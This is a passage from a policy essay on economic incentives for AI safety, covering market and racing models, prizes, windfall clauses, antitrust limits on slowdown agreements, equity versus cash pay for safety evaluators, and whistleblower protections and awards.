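Some safety work pays for itself through higher prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to one AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider pays nothing. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can then add its own safety training before the agencies compete for customers.

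The provider has a reason to prevent accidents because an agency will pay more for a safer model. Suppose the model saves each of five agencies $10 million a year but causes accidents that cost each of them $3 million. Each agency gains $7 million from using it. If the provider can negotiate 40% of that gain, it earns $2.8 million from each agency after running costs. Extra safety work costing $6 million would reduce each agency's accident costs to $1 million. Together the agencies would gain another $10 million before fees, but the provider would collect only $4 million of that, so it wouldn't do the work.

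Three policies could change its decision. In the table, the fine doubles what each accident costs an agency. The table excludes the cost of running the policies.

| Policy | Provider's profit | Agencies' total profit | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so no extra work | $14 million | $21 million | $0 |
| Subsidy of $3 million | $15 million | $27 million | −$3 million |
| Audit that requires the work | $12 million | $27 million | $0 |
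| Fine for accidents | $10 million | $24 million | $5 million |

Each policy raises the total from $35 million to $39 million. Audits and fines save public money, but they reduce the provider's profit, and Tsoy warns that strict rules could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy avoids these problems, but taxpayers fund it. Tsoy suggests recovering part of the subsidy through taxes on the companies involved. In this example the agencies gain $6 million from the subsidy, so they could pay for all of it and still be better off. The comparison is somewhat biased toward audits because Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

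A subsidy can also go to the wrong company. Suppose each agency wants 100 units of safety, the provider supplies 60, and the agency adds the other 40 itself. If a subsidy persuades the provider to supply 80, the agency cuts its contribution to 20 and the total is still 100. In Tsoy's model, it is then better to subsidise the agencies. Subsidising the provider increases total safety only once the provider supplies so much that the agencies add none themselves.

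Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, since each wants lower accident costs than its rivals. This may not be too much, because industry profit doesn't include the harm that accidents do to customers.

Tsoy's results cover everyday failures such as toxic language and bad advice, and explicitly exclude catastrophes. A travel agency has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help someone build a weapon, because the victims would mostly be strangers. More of the incentive to reduce risks like that has to come from penalties or public money.

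### Prizes for safety results

A prize rewards a result, regardless of what it cost to achieve. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £10,000 for a way to find longitude at sea to within one degree, and £20,000 for half a degree. The clockmaker John Harrison built a watch that was accurate enough, but officials wanted proof that other people could make copies. Parliament didn't settle the matter until 1773, when Harrison was 80.

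The officials had a point that also applies to AI. A method for detecting hidden aims in a model is worth far more if every developer can use it. A government or charity could therefore require the winner to publish the method, and pay only after outsiders have made it work on other companies' models.

Prizes suit inventions better than restraint. Nobody can define in advance which dangerous flaw a company should delay a model to fix, and a prize for delays would reward companies for having flaws. Prizes also pay the losers nothing, so if five equally good teams compete for $50 million, each can expect $10 million on average and has no financial reason to spend more than that. Such a prize might attract university groups and small firms, but it equals about six hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

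### Government contracts

A government can favour safer developers when it buys AI for its own use. Suppose an agency treats bids from certified developers as 10% lower than they are. If a certified company bids $105 million and an uncertified one bids $100 million, the agency counts the certified company's bid as $94.5 million, and the certified company wins. The government pays $5 million more than the lowest bid, and the certified company gets the profit on the contract.

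The US government already uses its purchasing to influence how companies build models. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes a July 2025 order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. A later order could add safety to these requirements.

However, whoever awards the contracts decides what counts as good behaviour, and may not want restraint. Anthropic lost its $200 million Pentagon contract because it insisted on limits. The largest developers can also afford to ignore such a preference. That contract was worth a little over 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A small company that sells mainly to governments would care much more.

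### Payment after the fact

A fund could pay for a safety measure once it has been in place for a year or two, based on how useful it seems to have been. By then outsiders may have examined the flaw it addresses and rivals may have copied the fix, so the fund can judge its value better than it could have beforehand.

The money is an incentive only if companies expect to receive it. Suppose the company in the invented case thinks there is a 50% chance that the fund will pay. To make up for the $20 million cost of the longer delay, the fund has to promise $40 million, the full value of the longer delay to the public. A fund with a record of paying reliably could promise much less.

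Small companies may also run out of money while they wait. An investor could advance the cash in return for a share of the later payment, but would want to be paid for the risk that the fund decides the work was useless.

### Sharing the winner's profits

Companies could also pay each other. Suppose two rivals are competing for $10 billion in profit, and one is considering a delay that would reduce its chance of winning from 50% to 40%. The delay would cost it $1 billion on average. If they had agreed that the winner would give the loser 30% of the profit, winning would be worth $7 billion and losing $3 billion, so the same delay would cost $400 million. With an equal split, the delay would cost nothing, but neither company would gain much by building a better product. To avoid paying a company just for being slow, the agreement could require the loser to show that it had held back for safety.

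Gan's results suggest that a smaller prize could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. When the prize fell from half of the industry's value to a quarter, the labs slowed down and the risk dropped from 75% to 49%. Gan attributes between 39% and 91% of the extra risk from racing to the contest for the prize, depending on the order of the calculation. If the risk starts at 25%, that share is between 20% and 69%.

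Paying a single lab to hold back achieves much less. If one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, the other two slow down only partly, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule holds all three to that pace, the risk falls to 6%. Slowing one lab therefore achieves 27% of the possible reduction.

The best-known proposal for sharing AI profits gives them to the public instead of to rivals. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests a profit threshold of about 1% of the world's economic output. At current output that is more than $1 trillion a year, over fifteen times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The paper argues that a company's directors can legally sign because the promise costs little on average and brings goodwill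 from staff, customers and governments. Its main purpose was to spread the wealth from AI, not to make AI safer.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found that a clause could also reduce the pressure to cut corners. In their model, each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The firm with the highest score wins, and its safety is the chance that there is no disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a firm and a disaster is worth 0. A number called enmity measures how much firms mind losing. If enmity is 0.5, a rival's safe win is worth 0.5. When the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

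safety = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead, with enmity at 0.5, chooses a safety of 0.6 and so accepts a 40% chance of disaster.

A windfall clause makes winning less profitable, so losing matters less to firms. If they pledge the whole prize, nobody gains by cutting corners and the winner is completely safe. Whether they would sign depends on how much they value the causes that get the money. In the model's main example, two firms decide before they know who is ahead. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 23% and each firm's expected payoff is about 0.58. With the whole prize pledged, there is no disaster, but a firm gets only the value it places on the donation, so it will sign only if it values the donation at least 58% as much as keeping the prize. With five firms, the race is more dangerous and this threshold drops to about 33%.

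Bova and colleagues find this encouraging, because companies have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous. But a company that cares mainly about profit might value a dollar given to charity at ten cents, and it would then refuse to sign in both cases.

When firms already know who is ahead, a smaller pledge is often enough. If the leader with a safety of 0.6 values donated money half as much as money it keeps, pledging 57% of the prize would make full safety its best choice and raise its expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.71. A leader so far ahead that it is already fully safe gains nothing by signing.

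In the model, any one competitor can block the clause by refusing to sign. The winner might also become so rich and powerful that no court could make it pay.

### The competition-law problem

Rival developers that agree to slow down and share profits closely resemble a cartel. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

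An agreement that restricts competition may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it thought low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a group can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

An agreement between AI companies to hold back a model carries more risk under competition law if one company pays the other. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), a drug company had paid potential rivals that agreed to keep cheaper versions of its testosterone gel off the market for years. The Supreme Court held that such payments can break competition law, and told lower courts to apply the rule of reason. A payment between AI companies would invite the same complaint, because customers would lose a product while the two companies shared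 the gain.

AI companies have already been sued over an alleged agreement to slow down, even though no payment is known to have been involved. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of other American AI companies supported the idea. Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The suit claims that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

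AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An exemption may also be unnecessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can recognise genuine safety cooperation. Gan notes that American guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, and would distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.

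Under that distinction, a shared safety standard has a reasonable chance of being allowed, but paying a rival to stay off the market has very little. Governments could avoid this problem by collecting a levy from every developer and paying out the money themselves, because companies that obey a law haven't made a deal with each other.

Rivals may also hold back without any agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is low, racing is the natural outcome. When it is intermediate, either racing or mutual restraint can persist, and when it is high, restraint persists but all-out racing doesn't. Firms in the high-risk case already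 have reason to pause without being paid. In the intermediate case, a temporary payment might move them from racing to restraint. Restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide their progress, so the money might be better spent on letting each firm see what its rival's unreleased models can do.

### The careless developer is the better bargain

Suppose two developers, Ash and Beech, have similar models, and safety work costs them the same:

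| Total safety spending | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| $0 | $200 million |
| $20 million | $80 million |
| $40 million | $20 million |
| $60 million | $10 million |

Ash has spent $40 million of its own money because its directors care about the public. Beech has spent nothing. A fund has $20 million to give away.

Ash deserves the money more, whether judged by contribution, sacrifice or its directors' motives. But rewarding Ash for past work prevents no harm this year, and paying for its next $20 million of safety work prevents only $10 million of harm, while paying for Beech's first $20 million prevents $120 million. The worried developer in Jensen and colleagues' model can lose out in a similar way, but because of the pressure of the race.

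However, if Ash sees that the fund pays whichever company has done the least safety work, it may do none on its next model. The harm from that model would then be $180 million higher, which is more than the fund prevented by paying Beech. Paying the careless developer therefore makes most sense if companies don't expect it and the fund never does it again, but a fund with a public budget can't easily keep its payments secret.

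### Combining penalties and rewards

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compared rewards with punishments in a simulated race. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skips them and may lose everything in a disaster. Teams tend to copy whoever does best. When skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the teams as a group do better by skipping them if the chance of disaster is below about 33%. Above about 78%, taking precautions spreads without rewards or punishments. Between those levels, everyone would be better off if all the teams took precautions, but skipping them spreads instead.

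Teams in this model reward and punish each other by changing speed rather than by paying money. A careful team can give up some of its own speed to slow down a careless rival, for example by reporting it, or to speed up another careful team by sharing knowledge or staff. In the middle range of risk, punishment usually reduced carelessness at least as much as rewards did. When the risk was low, however, effective punishment also discouraged teams from taking worthwhile risks, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards while the level of risk is unknown and penalties once it is clearly high. Teams that gave rewards stayed rare because careful teams that gave none did better. This suggests that companies won't reward each other for long and that the money has to come from outside.

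A government could use both. Suppose it expects each developer to keep the harm from its model to $80 million. It pays 40 cents for every dollar of harm below that baseline and charges 40 cents for every dollar above it. For a developer that cares only about money and starts where Beech did, the results are:

| Safety spending | Reward only | Charge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | **$0** | −$48 million | −$48 million |
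| $20 million | −$20 million | **−$20 million** | −$20 million |
| $40 million | −$16 million | −$40 million | **−$16 million** |
| $60 million | −$32 million | −$60 million | −$32 million |

The best choice in each column is in bold. With only a reward for verified results, the developer does nothing, because the reward never covers the whole cost. With only a charge, it stops at the baseline. With both, it spends $40 million and reduces the harm to $20 million. The government pays the developer $24 million and pays Ash the same amount for work Ash was already doing.

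Changing the baseline doesn't have to change this choice. If it were zero, the developer would pay 40 cents for every dollar of harm, and spending $40 million would still be cheapest. The developer's incentive therefore comes from the rate, while the baseline determines whether the developer pays the government or the government pays the developer. A government can choose the rate for its effects and set the baseline according to what it thinks developers owe the public, which removes much of the conflict between giving developers the right incentive and giving them what they deserve.

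Some of the conflict remains. Ash and Beech would receive equal payments from then on, although only Ash was careful before companies were paid for it. A separate award could recognise Ash's earlier care. A generous baseline could also attract opportunists, since a harmless model that nobody wants would earn $32 million. The government should pay only for models that people use.

The scheme also needs inspectors to verify the results, and those inspectors need the right incentives. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that AI companies must hire. If a government pays these regulators only when they catch an unsafe company, a regulator that deters all unsafe behaviour earns nothing, so it has no reason to keep investing in good tests. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. The government must be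 able to discover such misses itself.

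## Paying staff: salaries, equity and whistleblower awards

Employees who check AI models for safety also need the right incentives. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all advertised safety jobs that come with equity, so many of the people who check a model own part of the company that sells it. In 2024, mid-level engineers and researchers at the largest AI companies earned roughly $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity.

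None of the three companies is publicly known to tie evaluators' pay to how safe its models turn out to be. Microsoft has come closest. Since 2024 it has based part of its senior executives' bonuses on their cybersecurity work, which overlaps with AI safety but is much easier to audit.

### How shares discourage a warning

Suppose an evaluator owns $1.5 million in shares and finds a flaw that nobody can fix quickly. If she recommends cancelling the release and the company agrees, the share price falls by 20% and she loses $300,000. If she says nothing, the price holds unless the flaw causes an accident, which would cut it by 60% and cost her $900,000. With a 10% chance of an accident, silence costs her $90,000 on average, which is $210,000 less than she loses by speaking up.

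The employee would gain financially from speaking up only if the chance of an accident were above a third. Even if an accident would make her shares worthless, the chance would have to be above 20%. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however many people the accident hurts.

A short delay creates a much smaller conflict. If the company in the invented case is worth $30 billion, forgoing $30 million reduces its value by about 0.1%, or $1,000 on a holding of $1 million. The evaluator must therefore have lost her $1 million by losing the shares themselves, for instance because the company cancelled them or dismissed her before they vested, rather than through a fall in the share price.

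Some evidence from outside AI suggests that equity discourages staff from reporting misconduct. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found in 2016 that American companies granted ordinary employees more stock options during periods when the companies were misreporting their finances. Among those companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower. This is a correlation, and the companies may have had other reasons to grant more options, but it is what we would expect if options discourage reports.

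### Paying evaluators in cash

AI safety researchers have debated since 2024 whether companies should pay risk evaluators in cash instead of equity. An evaluator who received the same value in cash would lose nothing if the share price fell, so she would have one less reason to keep quiet about risks. Nobody would have to decide whether she deserves more, because the value of her pay would stay the same. She could still worry about losing her job, so cash would reduce the conflict of interest but not end it.

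The best objection to paying evaluators in cash rather than equity is that a warning is more credible when it costs its author money. Managers would find it harder to dismiss an evaluator whose recommendation would cut her own wealth by $300,000 than one with nothing to lose. Supporters of cash answer that a company with a sound process would respond to the evidence, whatever the warning cost the evaluator. They are right, but few people think AI companies' processes are that good yet.

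The better form of pay depends on whether evaluators fail to give warnings or managers fail to heed them. Suppose evaluators with shares report 50% of serious flaws and managers act on 90% of those reports, so the company deals with 45% of the flaws. Evaluators paid in cash might report 80%, but if managers act on only 60% of those reports, the company deals with 48%. Small changes in these made-up figures would reverse the result. Managers can also learn to trust evaluators whose earlier warnings were right, but they can't act on warnings that evaluators withhold.

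Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares might also isolate them. Colleagues who own shares may see them as outsiders or as members of a rival safety faction, and give them less information and support. A company could reduce this problem by offering cash to more of its staff, though the cost would then be more significant.

Cost is a serious objection to paying everyone in cash instead of equity, but a weak one to paying only evaluators that way. Replacing $600,000 of equity a year with cash would cost $600 million a year for a thousand engineers. For fifty evaluators it would cost $30 million a year, which is less than 0.04% of what Anthropic raised when it went public. A company can also sell investors the shares it would otherwise have given its evaluators.

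Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Testers write the reports, but executives decide whether to release the model, and they usually own far more shares. If the company pays only its testers in cash, their honest advice still goes to people who stand to lose a lot of money by following it. The case for cash is therefore stronger for senior decision-makers than for junior testers, although senior people have the most to lose by agreeing to it.

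Evaluators may have good reasons to want equity, such as plans to give the money away, support a family or pay for independent research later. Anyone who took cash instead of equity while Anthropic's valuation rose from about $380 billion to $1.5 trillion missed a nearly fourfold gain, before dilution. If a company cut its evaluators' equity without replacing the full value, some able researchers would move to teams that build products.

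Another suggestion is equity that pays only if AI turns out well. If the payout depends on the evaluator's own company succeeding safely, she still loses money when stopping a release helps a rival get ahead. She could stop the release and still collect if the payout depended instead on AI greatly improving the world, whoever builds it. Someone would then have to decide, possibly decades later, whether the world had improved enough. The condition also adds little incentive to prevent human extinction, since ordinary shares would be worthless then too, so it would matter most for harms that leave the company profitable.

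A more extreme idea is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then pay them a huge prize. This would exclude anyone who needs a salary, and evaluators who were short of money would be easier to influence. It would also pay nothing for correctly finding that a model was safe.

### Extra pay for a risky job

In 1776 Adam Smith observed that disagreeable work tends to pay more than pleasant work requiring similar skill. His most extreme example was the public executioner, who earned more for the amount of work he did than people in any ordinary trade. Economists call the extra pay a compensating wage differential. It should be just large enough to attract the last worker an employer needs, so workers who mind the job less are paid more than they would have accepted.

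Suppose an evaluator has a 5% chance each year of finding a flaw that would cost her $1 million to report. Her expected loss is $50,000 a year, so the job should pay at least that much more than a similar job without the risk. She would probably want more, because most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of losing their savings.

The market provides this premium only if applicants know about the risk and have other offers. A new graduate may not know how a company treated the last person who objected to a release, especially if that person signed an agreement not to discuss it.

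A higher salary also attracts people to the job without giving them a reason to speak up. The evaluator gets her extra $50,000 a year whether she reports a flaw or ignores it. After five years she has received $250,000 for accepting the risk, and if she then reports a flaw, that money falls $750,000 short of covering her loss.

Pooling the money would work better. If twenty evaluators each paid their $50,000 into a common fund, it would take in $1 million a year, enough to repay the one evaluator who, on average, loses $1 million each year. Like other insurance, the fund could be abused. An evaluator about to be dismissed anyway might file a weak report to claim a payout, so someone would need to check that each report had a reasonable basis.

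### Why safety work can pay less

People also accept lower pay for work they enjoy or admire, which is Smith's principle in reverse. The economist Scott Stern compared the job offers each biologist received and found that employers who let them pursue and publish science tended to offer less. If many researchers want to make AI safer, employers can hire them to do so for less than they could earn elsewhere.

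Suppose a hundred qualified people would do safety research at a non-profit for $200,000 a year, though all of them could earn more elsewhere. The non-profit can hire all of them for $20 million a year. To employ three hundred, it also has to attract people who care less about the mission and want $350,000. If it pays everyone equally, its wage bill rises to $105 million. The extra two hundred researchers then cost $425,000 each, because the original hundred also get a raise. This gives the non-profit a reason to stay small even when more research would be worth $350,000 a person.

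The pay gap is probably smaller inside AI companies, because safety researchers share many skills with product engineers and could switch teams. Government institutes and charities can't match the equity that either group gets.

If the only purpose of pay is to motivate work, it is fine to pay committed people less when they will do the job anyway. If people deserve pay for their contribution or sacrifice, low pay is harder to justify, because a researcher may earn less because she cares more. Low pay also keeps out equally committed people who have student debt or children to support.

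### Restored equity and legal defence

A company could promise by contract that if it dismisses an employee after she makes a reasonable safety report, all her shares vest at once. She would then be entitled to the shares without having to show that she deserved them. The promise would also encourage her to speak up, because she would know beforehand what she would keep.

Getting lost shares back doesn't always make up for the loss. Suppose an employee had 10,000 unvested shares worth $100 each when she reported a safety flaw. If a court orders the company to hand them over after the price has halved, she gets shares worth $500,000. A guarantee of $1 million in cash would protect her from the fall in price, but she would miss out if the price tripled. An independent trustee could hold the money or shares from the start, so that a hostile manager couldn't withhold them.

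Legal defence funds cover the legal costs of whistleblowing. Non-profits such as Whistleblower Aid and The Signals Network help employees find lawyers and disclose information safely. If a typical case cost $200,000, a $10 million fund could support fifty people. The fund would reimburse their legal costs or spare them from paying, but it would not be intended as a reward.

Legal advice is most useful before an employee makes a report, when a lawyer can explain which agencies she may contact, which documents she may keep and whether her contract is enforceable. Lawyers who work for a share of any award have less reason to take her case if it is unlikely to win money, as is true of many warnings about AI. A fund that pays for legal advice has to spend the money before anyone knows whether she is right, so it will sometimes help people whose fears are mistaken.

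### Protection from retaliation

Whistleblower laws mostly forbid employers from punishing people for reporting problems. They don't usually compensate people for losses that aren't punishment. If an evaluator keeps her job but her shares fall because the company took her advice, nobody has retaliated against her, so she gets nothing under these laws.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans large-scale AI developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks to a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce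 clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

That burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

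An employee who wins her case can recover damages, and the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. Under the law, falls in the value of equity don't count towards the damage that can make an incident catastrophic, presumably so that a stock-market loss isn't treated as a disaster. This exclusion doesn't obviously stop a dismissed evaluator from claiming her own lost shares as damages.

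LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps. The law doesn't make clear which employees count as responsible for safety incidents, and it doesn't protect contractors or outside testing organisations. A risk of 49 deaths would fall below its threshold for catastrophic risk. All employees can report violations of the law, including false public statements about catastrophic risks, but many dangerous things a developer might do are legal. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the threat of a lawsuit is a much stronger deterrent to a large company. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces some of the law's narrowness to late amendments to the bill.

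New York's existing law covers dangers to public health and safety, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can qualify. In September 2026, the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Anonymity can prevent losses that no court would fully repair, but it offers little protection when only a few people knew about the problem.

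The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a legal violation, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or a manager with the power to act. The bill wouldn't protect someone who went straight to the press.

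An employee who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. If she earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for eighteen months, she would be owed $900,000 in lost pay, before interest, instead of $450,000. The extra money penalises the employer and may help to cover losses that are hard to prove. It isn't a reward for the warning, because an employee who gave an equally useful warning and kept her job would get nothing.

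The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights. Senator Chuck Grassley's office said in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the government, and that 22 groups had endorsed the bill.

Despite this support, the bill hasn't yet become law. Senators introduced it on 15 May 2025 and sent it to committee, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page, listed no further action in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues call the proposal's best chance of a vote. In October the National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit, was still campaigning for Congress to pass the protections. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so the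 protections could pass then if the final version includes them.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, their staff, job applicants, shareholders, and relatives who could suffer retaliation through their own jobs. Covering relatives matters in AI because, as LawAI points out, both members of a couple in the San Francisco area often work in the industry. Since August 2026 the directive has covered reports of violations of the EU's AI Act. It requires member states to provide full compensation for retaliation under national law, and allows them to offer financial help. It also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public.

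The EU rules require a suspected breach of the law, though, so a serious risk that the AI Act permits may not qualify. They would also be of little use to an engineer dismissed in California.

### Awards for whistleblowers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays people who help it catch violations of securities law. To qualify, someone must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The SEC awards them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, depending on how important the information was, how much they helped and whether they used the company's internal reporting system. It can pay less if they took part in the violation or waited too long to report it.

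If the largest possible award is $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30%, unless something counts against the whistleblower. The money comes from a fund financed by penalties, so the victims don't pay. People can apply anonymously through a lawyer. SEC rules also forbid companies to stop anyone from contacting the agency, even by contract.

Suppose the company in the invented case told investors that it had tested its model for a particular flaw, and the evaluator proves that it hadn't. If the SEC collects $40 million, she gets between $4 million and $12 million, far more than the $1 million she lost. A colleague who supplied the same evidence and lost nothing could get just as much. The award gives staff an incentive to report and perhaps rewards their contribution, but it isn't a measure of what they sacrificed.

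Staff whose main duties are compliance or internal audit face extra restrictions, because companies already pay them to find problems. They can often qualify for an award if they first report internally and then wait 120 days. It isn't clear whether an AI evaluator would count as compliance staff. If so, the company could release the model the evaluator reported on before the 120 days are over.

The main rules differ in what they offer:

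| Rules | Protection from retaliation | Repayment of losses | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Damages and legal costs | None |
| Federal AI bill, proposed | Employees and contractors, current and former | Double back pay, damages and legal costs | None |
| EU rules, in force | Employees, contractors and some relatives | Full compensation under national law | None required |
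| SEC programme, in force | People who report securities violations to the SEC | Double back pay and legal costs | 10–30% of penalties collected |

Awards seem to bring in more reports. The SEC received about 3,000 tips in 2012, the first full year of its award programme, and nearly 25,000 in 2024. But two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips, and greater publicity may explain some of the remaining growth. By late 2024 the agency had received more than 100,000 tips and paid about $2.2 billion to 444 people. Fewer than one in 200 tips had led to an award, though some were still under investigation.

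Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care workers can often sue under the False Claims Act, which gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. These awards may explain part of the gap, but health care may also differ in other ways, such as how easily a nurse or clerk can spot a false bill.

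Awards would be much less useful if they attracted many worthless claims. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that stronger financial incentives under the False Claims Act led to more lawsuits, and that the government joined a larger share of them and companies settled a larger share. If the money had mainly attracted worthless claims, both shares would probably have fallen.

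These findings are encouraging for AI cases that resemble fraud. If a company lies to investors about its safety testing, a court can check its claims against documents, and the SEC's existing programme already covers such lies. This is more relevant now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market, because it must make regular public statements that its staff can compare with what happens inside the company.

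Whistleblower awards based on penalties reward evidence of wrongdoing, such as fraud, better than they reward prevention. If an evaluator warns her company that a model might cause a disaster and the company fixes the flaw, there may be no violation and no penalty, so she gets no award. She would be paid more if the company ignored her, broke the law and got caught.

California's penalties for AI developers are also too small to support large awards. The maximum penalty under SB 53's main reporting rules is $1 million per violation. If California adopted the SEC's 30% rate, the largest award for one violation would be $300,000, less than a third of what the hypothetical evaluator lost. A case with a single violation wouldn't meet the SEC's threshold, which requires a penalty of more than $1 million.

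A government could instead pay a fixed sum, such as $500,000, when an independent panel confirms that a report revealed a serious and previously unaddressed danger. It could pay even if the company fixed the problem the next day. But the panel would have to judge the danger without an accident to examine, and staff might leave an easily fixed flaw in place so that they could report it for money. Paying less to people who caused the problem or delayed reporting it, as the SEC does, would weaken that incentive.

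Awards also arrive slowly. The National Whistleblower Center campaigns against what it calls "crippling delays" in the SEC programme. An evaluator who has lost her income can't pay her rent with an award that might come in five years, so even if a programme is generous, whistleblowers still need legal defence funds and emergency grants.

### Staff who leave no record

Many people make sacrifices for safety without reporting anything. An engineer might move to a lower-paid team because she doesn't want to work on a dangerous project, or turn down a job offer without telling anyone why. Retaliation laws do little for her because she hasn't disclosed anything. California's general employment law protects people who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but most risky AI work is legal.

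An awards programme can't identify everyone who turned down a job over safety concerns, and it shouldn't pay everyone who claims to have done so. A fund could ask for a copy of the offer and a note written at the time, but an offer letter doesn't establish why someone refused the job, which may have been for an unrelated reason such as the commute. If notes could help people win awards, people would also start writing them about jobs they never wanted.

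Companies can help more directly by letting employees decline particular projects without losing pay. An engineer earning $400,000 could then move to another team on the same salary, without having to prove in court that her fears were justified. Some people would use the rule to avoid boring work, so the company might limit how often they could use it. It would also have to protect bonuses and promotions, or employees who declined a project would lose money a year later instead.

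Higher pay at government institutes and non-profits is probably the most practical way to compensate people who leave the industry. Suppose an institute gives each of its 200 researchers an extra $50,000 a year. If 40 of them turned down better-paid jobs at AI companies for the sake of safety, the institute spends $10 million a year to get $2 million to those 40. That is a poor way to compensate past sacrifices, because four-fifths of the money goes to other people. The raise may still be a good incentive if it attracts more researchers or persuades them to stay. It also spares researchers from having to prove they rejected an offer or explain their motives.

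Paying evaluators in cash has a similar advantage, because it reduces in advance the money they stand to lose by judging honestly. It helps evaluators who informally talk a manager out of a release as well as those who file formal reports, but it doesn't help people who never took the job.

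## What payment does to motives, and whether it buys extra safety

Paying people for safety wastes money if they would have done the same work unpaid, and does harm if it makes them less willing to help. In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* that paying blood donors could leave hospitals with less blood. Economists were sceptical, since people usually supply more of something when the price rises. But if Titmuss's argument also holds for AI evaluators, a generous award for reporting flaws could lead to fewer reports.

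### How a reward can put people off

*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) offers an explanation based on reputation. In their model, people do good because they care about the cause, because they want the reward, and because they want to look like someone who cares and isn't greedy. Other people see the act but have to guess the reason. If the evaluator reports a flaw without being paid, her colleagues will conclude that she cares about the public, but if she stands to collect $2 million, they can't tell whether she did it for the public or for the money. The same reasoning applies to how she sees herself, so a reward can affect her even if nobody else knows about it.

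A simplified version of their formula, which leaves out the wish not to look greedy, is:

average contribution = concern + (taste for money × reward) + (interest in reputation × clarity)

clarity = 1 ÷ (1 + d² × reward²)

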